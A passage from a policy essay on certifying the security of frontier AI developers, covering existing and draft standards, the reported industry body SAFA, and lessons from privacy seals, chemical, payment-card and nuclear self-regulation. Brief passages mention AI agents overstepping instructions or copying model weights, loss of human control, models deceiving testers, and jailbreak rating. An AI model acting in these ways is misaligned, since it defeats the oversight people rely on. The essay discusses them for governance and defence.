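In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes a system and the controls it has chosen for it. The accountant then gives an opinion on whether the controls are well designed and, in the more demanding "Type 2" report, whether they worked over a period of months.

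A customer can learn from an accountant's report whether a supplier removes former employees' accounts, for instance. But the supplier decides which systems the report covers. The accountant mostly checks records and procedures, and nobody has to test the systems by attacking them with the skill and patience of an intelligence service.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI, published in December 2023 by two international standards bodies. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, it requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private certifiers, rather than the standards bodies, inspect companies. Since 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for these certifiers. In January 2026 Britain's national accreditation service approved its first certifier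 for the scheme.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. CEPA calls the certificate AI's first global trust mark and argues that it reassures nervous corporate customers. These certificates show that AI companies will submit to outside audits when customers care about the result, but they are much weaker evidence that the companies can prevent theft. A company can have an orderly process for managing AI risks and still suffer incidents like the intrusion into Anthropic's business systems or the recorder in OpenAI's conference room. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 42001 specifies an attacker that a company must be able to withstand, so a company could satisfy both and still be at SL2.

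### Standards still in draft

The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, is working on a standard for defending against the most dangerous attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft published in March, assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state.

The draft calls for an air-gapped research network at the developer. Inside it, the weights sit in enclaves, smaller systems that run only tested and digitally signed code. Each enclave occupies a single building, and a physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if every other defence fails. Staff would have to carry larger transfers out on encrypted storage devices, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The buildings must meet the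 rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms containing secret material. They have shielding against stray radio signals and double-door entrances that stop one person from following another in, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

A certifier couldn't use this draft as it stands. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff, and it leaves many exact values to each company. It also has the company's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, approve the company's facilities, and an outside certifier would have to take over that role.

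Some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips depend on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and that commercial chip makers don't design against physical attack. They also leave open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help. Thiergart argued in 2025 that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry, which also depends on many technical staff who aren't US citizens.

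The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also lists working prototypes among the planned results. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but according to the acknowledgements, contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

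NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI by writing overlays, sets of changes that fit the general catalogue to a particular use. Its project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, includes a planned overlay for AI developers. NIST intends to connect that overlay's controls with existing guidance on secure software development and on the misuse of powerful models. The project got its current name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". At that point, NIST had not yet published a draft of the developers' overlay.

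NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allow, according to its January outline (NIST, 2026). The outline assumes that the systems need protection suited to "moderate" impact, which in federal usage means that a breach could cause serious harm, but not severe or catastrophic harm. NIST says it will revisit this assumption. If it doesn't, a scheme for frontier developers would need to start from a higher level of protection.

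Other recent government guidance deals with AI agents that overstep their instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST and the American signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NSA and CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices. It advises developers to restrict the channels through which an agent could copy model weights, and to work with independent auditors. It also defines incidents and near misses, which would help a scheme like FASSO decide what members must report. However, the definitions cover only actions that nobody told the agent to take, so the scheme would need separate definitions for theft by spies. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed an update of the agency's general incident-response guidelines as future work.

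Britain's AI Security Institute is also helping to develop best practice. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says this work could later inform formal standards, but the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements.

Industry groups have produced work that a certification scheme might use. The Coalition for Secure AI, which began in 2024 and includes Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, develops open standards and best practices. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recently proposed a method for rating jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Ferreira (2026) reported in November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the method scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The method could help a certifier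 that also examined misuse, but it doesn't measure how well a company protects its model weights.

The security company Opaque has proposed an open standard that ties model weights to approved hardware. If it worked, a certifier could monitor part of a company's security automatically between audits. But *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) found that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

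A scheme could still begin before these drafts are finished, because general security standards already cover many ordinary controls. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND recommends for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance, including SP 800-53 and the payment card rules. They found no detailed standard for several important measures, including monitoring how software interacts with the weights, having a team regularly try to steal the weights, and vetting investors who could influence the company. FASSO's standards committee would have to write those requirements itself and test them in working data centres before auditors could apply them consistently.

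## What are Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planning?

By September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning an industry body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It would write standards for the most capable models and approve auditors, and no government agency would oversee it. Earlier that year, the heads of all three companies had asked for something stronger. SAFA resembles the proposed FASSO in some ways, but most of SAFA's reported work concerns how models behave, and only part of it would protect the models from theft.

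### What the three chief executives asked for

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the strictest proposal. His June 2026 paper, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that frontier models need the kind of control that the Federal Aviation Administration exercises over aircraft. Outsiders would have to test every model above a certain size for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could then block a dangerous model's release or reverse it. The testers could be officials, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. A developer that can't release a model until it passes would be in much the same position as one that needs a certificate, though Amodei did not use that term.

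This went well beyond Anthropic's earlier position. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought the risks were too unclear for detailed laws, and it later backed laws that mainly required developers to disclose what they were doing. Amodei now considered the risks clear enough for binding rules, and cited the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model as the main example.

Amodei also wanted strong security standards for model weights. The same month, Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed policy framework. It would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to protect their weights, training systems and internal development against outsiders and insiders. They would describe their security to the public in general terms and give a government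 agency the details on request. They would also have to attack their own defences regularly and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them.

The framework has stricter requirements for testing models than for checking security. An independent evaluator would have to review a developer's claims about catastrophic risk, but no outside auditor would have to inspect its security programme. The framework only suggests trials in which government agencies help test the defences. It proposes fines for skipping evaluations, failing to publish a safety framework and failing to report incidents. It lists none for weak security itself, although an agency might treat a badly protected model as a catastrophic risk. The "annual certification" is a self-attestation in which the developer declares that it has followed its own rules. The developer would face penalties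 if the declaration were materially false.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a different plan on 14 July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body that the industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. It would be modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The new body's board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Any developer whose model passed a threshold on the body's benchmarks would count as a frontier developer, regardless of its country or whether it published the model's weights.

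Frontier developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger grew.

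Hassabis put less emphasis on security than Amodei did. His plan encourages frontier developers to maintain strong internal cybersecurity and vet important staff, but it would make only the model tests compulsory. A developer at SL2 could therefore pass every required test and lawfully sell a model that a foreign intelligence service had already copied.

OpenAI's Sam Altman took the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a model. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Altman's proposed American-led international forum would certify countries and companies, and use access to markets and frontier models to make them comply.

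| | Who would run it | What would make developers comply |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposal | A federal agency, possibly with private testers it authorises | The government could block or reverse a release |
| Hassabis's proposal | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Nothing at first; later, a model that failed could not enter the US market |
| Altman's proposal | An American-led international forum | Access to markets and frontier models |
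| SAFA | The industry | Undisclosed as of late September 2026 |

### How the government dropped out

Hassabis's plan won unusual praise from rivals. Axios reported that Altman and Elon Musk welcomed it and that an Anthropic co-founder called it excellent. Representatives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began to meet regularly that month, according to *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. At first they wanted a public-private body with federal oversight.

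The White House had drafted an executive order to create one. The draft failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and officials had effectively shelved it before the end of the summer. 财联社 also blames disagreement within the industry. The fullest account, 李's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on another Chinese financial site, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, who had both questioned new AI rules.

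The two explanations are compatible, because objections from powerful businessmen can lead officials to stop supporting a draft. Both men also had commercial reasons to object. Meta would have had to submit its strongest models for testing, and Nvidia would have sold fewer chips in a slowdown. But no official has given either explanation on the record.

The administration was already divided. In July Axios found that it defended deregulation in public while officials admitted in private that they couldn't leave the industry entirely alone. Fear of cyberattacks had led officials to intervene twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But on 14 September Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax".

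李 adds that after the order stalled, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. If that is true, SAFA has some official encouragement, and its standards might later become the basis for law. The claim deserves caution because it comes from unnamed sources and suits the companies, which don't want to look as if they created SAFA to avoid regulation.

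The order of events counts somewhat against that suspicion, because Amodei and Hassabis both asked for compulsory tests before the plan for a purely private body emerged. In September OpenAI also said it would support bipartisan bills on catastrophic risk. But the companies risk little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass. Their support for a bill that gave a federal agency power over SAFA itself would be stronger evidence against the suspicion.

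### What the companies have confirmed

OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. Its global policy chief, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane saw no need for an exemption from competition law. Spokespeople for Anthropic and Google didn't immediately respond to questions. OpenAI said the three companies were working on a self-regulatory body and that the work had grown out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

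Three days before the briefing, Amodei publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The three companies were already discussing a safety standards body by then, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

Almost everything else comes from unnamed sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Other outlets repeated the story but added little independent confirmation. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarised it for The Next Web on 28 September, but The Next Web had not verified it independently. The name SAFA was still tentative.

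The same unnamed sources said the working group had discussed candidates for the top posts, including Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. 财联社 reports that the companies had approached Krishnan. 李 cautions that they hadn't approached every candidate and that some may no longer have been under consideration.

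Two researchers were candidates for scientific adviser, and either might face a conflict of interest. Paul Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, so Anthropic and Google might doubt his neutrality in a dispute with OpenAI. Beth Barnes heads METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. If METR wanted SAFA to approve it as an auditor, Barnes would have to stay out of the decision. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field, but SAFA would need rules for handling them before it opened.

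### How much of SAFA's work would be security?

SAFA reportedly aims to set common safety and security standards. 李 lists four functions: supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for incident reports, specifying how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and qualifying independent auditors.

Testing before release mainly examines what a model can do and whether someone can get it to do harm. The results matter indirectly for security, because a model that is very good at hacking needs better protection from thieves. Google DeepMind's framework bases its recommended security levels on a model's capabilities. But a thief can steal a model while its developer is still using it only internally. Testing also creates a risk by giving more people access to an unreleased model. Anthropic would require evaluators with privileged access to protect it in proportion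 to the harm a breach could do, and SAFA could adopt the same rule.

Incident reports would cover both security and behaviour, but their value for security depends on what counts as an incident. Anthropic's framework includes stealing a model's weights or maliciously altering them, and gives the developer 15 days to report it. On the companies' accounts, neither Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic nor the recorder at OpenAI would have met this definition. An engineer's taking of chip-design documents from Google would not have met it either. Cathedral's findings might still have reached the government through the framework's separate duty to report the results of security tests. A scheme meant to protect training methods as well as weights would need a wider definition that also covers near misses.

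SAFA could do the most for security by turning old promises into defined practices. In July 2023 all three companies promised the White House to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased weights. A company can claim to have kept such a promise after spending almost any amount. SAFA could replace it with specific requirements, for instance that two people approve every transfer of weights and that models with a given ability meet a named security level. Google DeepMind, whose own test compares its security with that of competitors, would then have a fixed minimum to meet. However, the reports don't specify which commitments SAFA would take up, and it could begin with promises about testing or about labelling AI-generated images.

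SAFA would be accrediting auditors when it qualified them, and it could accredit them to evaluate models or to test security. These jobs require different skills, and someone who can tell whether a model is deceiving its testers may not know how to search a data centre's access logs for a spy. If SAFA approved only model evaluators, a developer could pass an audit by accredited auditors without anyone having tried to steal the weights.

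### Which developers would take part?

The founders had not decided who could join. 李 reports that Meta and many other developers that release their model weights publicly were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. SAFA would set the standards and benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. Those developers could therefore come under its rules if their models became capable enough, but it isn't clear what would oblige them to cooperate.

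Their absence would weaken SAFA even as a source of reassurance. In the earlier assurance game, protecting was the better choice once the chance that the rival protected exceeded two-thirds. Suppose a company has four rivals, a single careless one is enough to spoil the benefit, and the company gives each a 70% chance of protecting its models. The chance that all four do so is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If SAFA raised the figure for two of them to 95%, the chance would rise to 0.95² × 0.7², or about 44%, which is still below two-thirds. Protecting would become the better choice only if the company gave each of the other two a chance of about 86%. These figures are invented, but Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety likewise depends on evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, which a body with three members can't supply.

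Open-weight developers pose a further difficulty because they have little reason to guard a model's weights after publishing them. They still need security before release, when an intruder could tamper with the training data or take the model before its tests were complete. Testing matters more for these models because nobody can recall the weights later. Hassabis's proposal would have applied the same tests to open and closed models. A sensible security standard, however, would distinguish between weights that a developer means to keep secret and weights it means to publish.

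The working group was also divided over whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work. According to 李, some members of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more. Nobody had decided how the two bodies would divide the work. A new testing centre would create a security risk because it might have access to unreleased models from all three companies at once, and a spy could attack it instead of the best-defended developer. SAFA would need to meet at least the standard it set for its members.

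### What would SAFA still need?

As described in September, SAFA had partial versions of three of the four parts of a compliance scheme: someone to run it, requirements, and a way to check compliance. It had no stated means of enforcement, which is the fourth part.

The planned organization had three wealthy founders and a list of possible leaders, but no published charter. Its voting rules matter as much as the choice of chief executive. If each founder had one vote, any two could outvote the third on a standard that was expensive for it. If decisions had to be unanimous, the company with the weakest security could block any rule it didn't already meet.

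The requirements would include standards for testing and incident reports. Writing a security standard would fit the stated aim, but it isn't one of the four functions. If the founders wrote one, they would have to deal with the gaps that Mitch and colleagues found in existing standards.

SAFA would approve auditors to check compliance. Its four functions don't include deciding whether a developer has passed or issuing certificates to developers or their models. FASSO would leave the pass decision to a certification committee. Under SAFA, if an auditor found that hundreds of people could copy a developer's weights, the developer could carry on without fixing the problem.

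Enforcement is the largest gap. Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers had not been set out. A promise to publish audit results would be a start, but SAFA would still be relying on embarrassment to deter cheating. In the earlier worked example, that embarrassment would have to cost a company at least $968 million. FASSO, by contrast, could withdraw a certificate. SAFA might expel a member, but it has only three, so expelling one would remove a third of its membership and probably a large share of its budget.

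## Has industry certification worked without government force?

Under the reported plans, SAFA could do little more than embarrass a developer that ignored its auditors. Private schemes in other industries have used penalties ranging from mild embarrassment to the loss of a company's livelihood, and those with the mildest penalties have the worst record.

### Website privacy seals

TRUSTe began in the late 1990s, when a group of American internet companies wanted to head off privacy laws. It let approved websites display a seal for a fee, which later reached $7,999 a year for the largest members. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves.

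*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether websites with the seal were safer than those without it. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites, entered a new email address in each sign-up form to count the junk mail that followed, and installed each download on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, compared the results for about half a million popular websites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a stricter rival, BBBOnLine.

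| | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's seal appeared on 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. A visitor who saw the seal therefore had more reason to worry than one who saw no seal.

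Privacy seals can suffer from what economists call adverse selection, in which an offer mostly attracts the people it is least meant for. Health insurance sold at a single price, for example, appeals most to people who know they are ill. A famous, honest shop gains little from a privacy seal because customers already trust it, while a company that spreads spyware gains a lot and can get the seal just as easily if the certifier hardly checks.

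TRUSTe did little to check the websites it certified. It revoked two certificates in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The quality of its members also fell over time. Judged by their later behaviour, none of the 28 websites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. Respected members such as Microsoft had given the seal a good reputation, and later applicants could benefit from it until visitors noticed the decline.

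TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It could also fairly object that it certified privacy practices, whereas SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and spyware. But a website could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so the seal left out much of what visitors cared about. A SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same weakness as evidence that a developer's model weights are safe.

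BBBOnLine did better, though it had so few members that its advantage could be due to chance. It examined applicants in detail and admitted only companies that already belonged to a local Better Business Bureau, an association that handles complaints about businesses. The process was slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman counted them. It later closed the programme to new applicants. A certifier for frontier AI would have perhaps a dozen companies to inspect, so it could examine each one thoroughly, but it would still have to persuade them to apply.

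In the earlier worked example, raising its security to the proper level costs the developer about $968 million, including the cost of lost time. Suppose a certificate brings in extra business worth V. If the auditors only read policy documents, any developer will join as long as V exceeds the fee, and none will improve. If the auditors are strict and V is $300 million, only developers that were already secure will join, so the certificate will be accurate but won't change anyone's security. A strict certificate will make a careless developer improve only if V is more than $968 million.

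### Chemical companies without sanctions

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies far from Bhopal also lost the public's trust. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and people who didn't live near a plant made little distinction between companies. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

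Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes. The codes set out more than 100 management practices but didn't specify how much pollution companies had to cut. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could in principle achieve by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the results to the association with its chief executive's signature. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to comply.

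King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), investigated whether this was enough. American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so the two researchers could follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. For each branch of the industry and each year, they then estimated the emissions E* to expect from a plant with s employees:

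E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

α, β₁ and β₂ are the values that best fit the plants in that branch and year. A plant with actual emissions E above E* was dirtier than its size and products would explain.

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as adverse selection would predict. Large companies and well-known ones were also more likely to join, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

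Members also did not improve faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but this second test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. It is safer to conclude that the programme had no visible benefit for its members' emissions than that it made them worse.

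A simple before-and-after comparison would have made Responsible Care look effective, because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The cuts did speed up after 1990, but mainly among non-members. The programme may have led campaigners to concentrate on companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Neither explanation gives much reason to think a certificate can distinguish good companies from bad ones.

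King and Lenox's explanation for the failure also applies to AI. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting the fish they live on, but the chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can repair by changing what people think instead of what its members do. AI developers are in a similar position, since most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on outsiders.

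Some doubt that the programme needed sanctions. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, attributed its success mostly to pressure from executives of leading companies, who confronted laggards at industry meetings. Those meetings did take place, but the emissions data show little sign that the programme succeeded.

The association later added outside checks. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new, compulsory security programme included third-party verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, the research played a direct role in improving the programme.

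It is harder to show that the new rules changed how plants operated than that the criticism led to the new rules. Emissions were already falling everywhere, so crediting the outside checks would require evidence that members improved faster than similar non-members after the checks began. There is also reason to expect a modest effect, because an auditor who inspects a management system can confirm that a company sets and reviews targets, but the company may still have chosen easy ones.

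### How card networks discipline shops

A shop that accepts cards has a contract with a bank, called the acquiring bank, which collects payment from the customer's bank. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks. The networks' joint council writes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which lists security measures for anyone who handles card data. The council has no legal authority over shops.

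*ICYMI*, a guide by the law firm McDermott, describes how PCI DSS reaches businesses through a chain of contracts. Each card network includes the standard in its operating rules, which bind the acquiring banks. The banks then include it in their agreements with shops and the shops' suppliers. If a bakery stores card numbers that it should have deleted, the network can charge the bank and the bank can charge the bakery, so the bakery never has to deal with the network.

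The regular charges are moderate. The council publishes no list of penalties, but according to industry sources cited in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025), they range from $5,000 to $100,000 a month. The costs after a theft of card data can be much higher, and *The Liability Merchants Face After Payment Card Incidents* (Law360, 2016) points out that many merchants don't realise what they have agreed to pay. The most severe penalty is losing the ability to accept cards, which few shops could survive.

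Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops, had passed an assessment against PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, before thieves took the details of more than 100 million cards in 2008. Visa removed it from the list of compliant companies for some weeks, and Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to the banks that had issued Visa cards. The case shows that card networks can impose serious penalties, and also that a company can pass an assessment and still be very vulnerable to attack.

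Even with these penalties, many companies don't fully comply. Verizon, which also assesses card security, has published compliance rates for years. Security Management's *Payment Problems* reports Verizon's figures for 2016 and 2019, and Park and Hastings report the later ones.

| Year | Companies complying fully with PCI DSS |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |
| 2022 | 32.4% |
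| 2023 | 14.3% |

The fall in 2023 probably exaggerates the problem, because companies were preparing for a new version of the standard. A company that misses a single requirement also counts as not fully compliant, so a low rate doesn't mean most companies have poor security. But many do let their security weaken between assessments. According to Digital Transactions, 80% of the companies in Verizon's 2015 report failed an interim assessment. Verizon described a pass as proof of compliance only at the time of the assessment and only for the systems the assessor had sampled. Some firms approved to scan websites for weaknesses have also missed known flaws.

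It is hard to say how much PCI DSS has reduced theft. Park and Hastings write that it reduces card fraud, but they cite only a master's thesis and a book chapter on managing compliance. Thieves have changed their methods over the past twenty years, and banks have introduced chip cards, so total fraud is a poor measure of the standard's effect.

The same researchers compare PCI DSS with three sets of legal rules and conclude that stronger enforcement goes with better compliance. They give PCI DSS a success rate of 32%, against 92% for HIPAA, the American law on health data, 87% for the European Union's data protection law and 70% for its cybersecurity directive, NIS2. The conclusion may well be right, but these figures don't support it. The rate for HIPAA comes from the formula

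success rate = 1 − 10,000 × (penalties ÷ organisations covered).

HIPAA's score of roughly 91% is based on about 22 penalties in 2022 among at least 2.5 million organisations. A regulator that never punished anyone would score 100%. The multiplier is also arbitrary, and using 100,000 instead would reduce HIPAA's score to about 12%. The NIS2 figure is the share of EU countries projected to have put the directive into national law, so it doesn't measure what companies did.

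Their explanation of weak enforcement is more convincing. An acquiring bank earns money from the shops it is supposed to police, and a shop that feels harshly treated can move to another bank. Card networks also earn money from every card payment. They can threaten to cut off a corner shop, but hardly a supermarket chain, and frontier developers would all be large enough to be similarly hard to threaten.

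### Do the card networks depend on government powers?

Mitch and colleagues conclude from PCI DSS and the American electricity industry's standards that enforcement depends on "government-authorized powers" even when an industry runs the scheme. If so, a private body without those powers would be unlikely to discipline AI developers. The claim is right about electricity, where the industry body couldn't penalise companies until Congress gave it that power in 2005.

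Payment card security certification has depended little on government force. The card networks issued the first version of their standard, PCI DSS, in 2004, and it applies worldwide through contracts. Only a few American states have written any of it into law. In 2007 Minnesota banned shops from keeping certain card data after a sale. In 2009 Nevada required businesses that accept cards to comply with PCI DSS, and in 2010 Washington State protected compliant businesses from some claims by banks. Shops outside these states still had to meet the standard.

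Commenting on the first state law to adopt the standard, the law firm Constantine Cannon (2009) argued that merchants already faced severe penalties from Visa and Mastercard, and called this an "arrogation of governmental power" without a government's accountability. The firm was defending merchants' interests, but it assumed that the networks could punish merchants before any state helped them. Mitch and colleagues name the council, rather than a law or an agency, as the source of the scheme's authority.

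The claim that industry certification needs government force holds only in a weak sense. The card networks behind PCI DSS need courts that enforce contracts and competition law that lets them set common rules, but every business agreement needs that much from the state. Unlike most industry bodies, the networks control access to card payments, which almost every shop needs. A private scheme can therefore enforce its rules without special legal powers, although PCI DSS also shows that those who can do so may be reluctant to.

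### Nuclear operators inspecting each other

In March 1979 one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident told the nuclear industry to police its own standards of excellence as well as meet stricter government rules. That December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees writes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Afterwards the companies recognised that an accident at the worst plant could shut down even the best-run ones.

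INPO's inspections are much more thorough than a TRUSTe application or a Responsible Care self-assessment. *Changing Business as Usual* describes the inspections as they were around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They studied the site's data for two weeks and spent another two weeks at the site, where they also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two.

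The inspectors then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and told them every site's grade. A chief executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it could hire inspectors who understood a reactor as well as the people running it.

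A bad grade also cost an operator money. The operators insured their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by its customers. NEIL had access to INPO's grades and charged well-graded sites lower premiums. An operator that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight, and none ever tried. Because the utilities all helped to pay for an accident at any of their plants, each had a direct interest in the others' safety. The government strengthened NEIL's position by requiring reactor owners to carry property insurance.

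*Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO with helping make the industry safer. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and radiation accident rates fell to about a sixth of their 1980s level. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, criticised both bodies for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and questioned whether INPO could be impartial when the industry paid for it.

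INPO's most famous success depended on the NRC. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. For more than two years INPO sent letters, held meetings and carried out more inspections, but the owner didn't fix the problems. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and its criticism helped to remove several top executives.

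INPO could report a stubborn operator to an agency with the power to close its plant, an arrangement that Rees, quoted by King and Lenox, called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely had to report anyone because everyone knew that it could.

The utilities' handling of coal ash suggests what they might have done without such an agency. They opposed federal rules on storing the toxic ash and offered a voluntary plan instead, and the government held off on regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam at a Tennessee power station gave way and released more than a billion gallons of wet ash over the surrounding land and into rivers. The station's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants that INPO inspected. One dam failure doesn't prove that voluntary plans are useless, and managers fear a reactor accident more than an ash spill. Still, the same company faced private scrutiny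 in both businesses, and it was far stronger in the one with a powerful regulator.

INPO is still operating, and its chief executive spoke at the regulator's 2026 conference (NRC's *Special plenary session transcript 2026* (2026)). AI developers would find INPO hard to copy. American utilities mostly sold power in their own regions at prices that governments supervised, so they lost little by showing each other their weaknesses. An inspector on loan from Google to Anthropic would see information that Google could use to compete. INPO also keeps its grades from the public, which encourages frankness but prevents customers from rewarding a well-run plant.

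### Who could put pressure on AI developers?

The card networks and the NRC could each take away something that the companies they oversaw couldn't replace, while TRUSTe and the chemical association controlled little that their members needed. Writing for Tuck School of Business about self-regulation in general, King similarly concluded that effective programmes draw on impartial checks and outside coercion, such as pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. If the government stays out, an AI certification scheme will need some other outsider that developers depend on.

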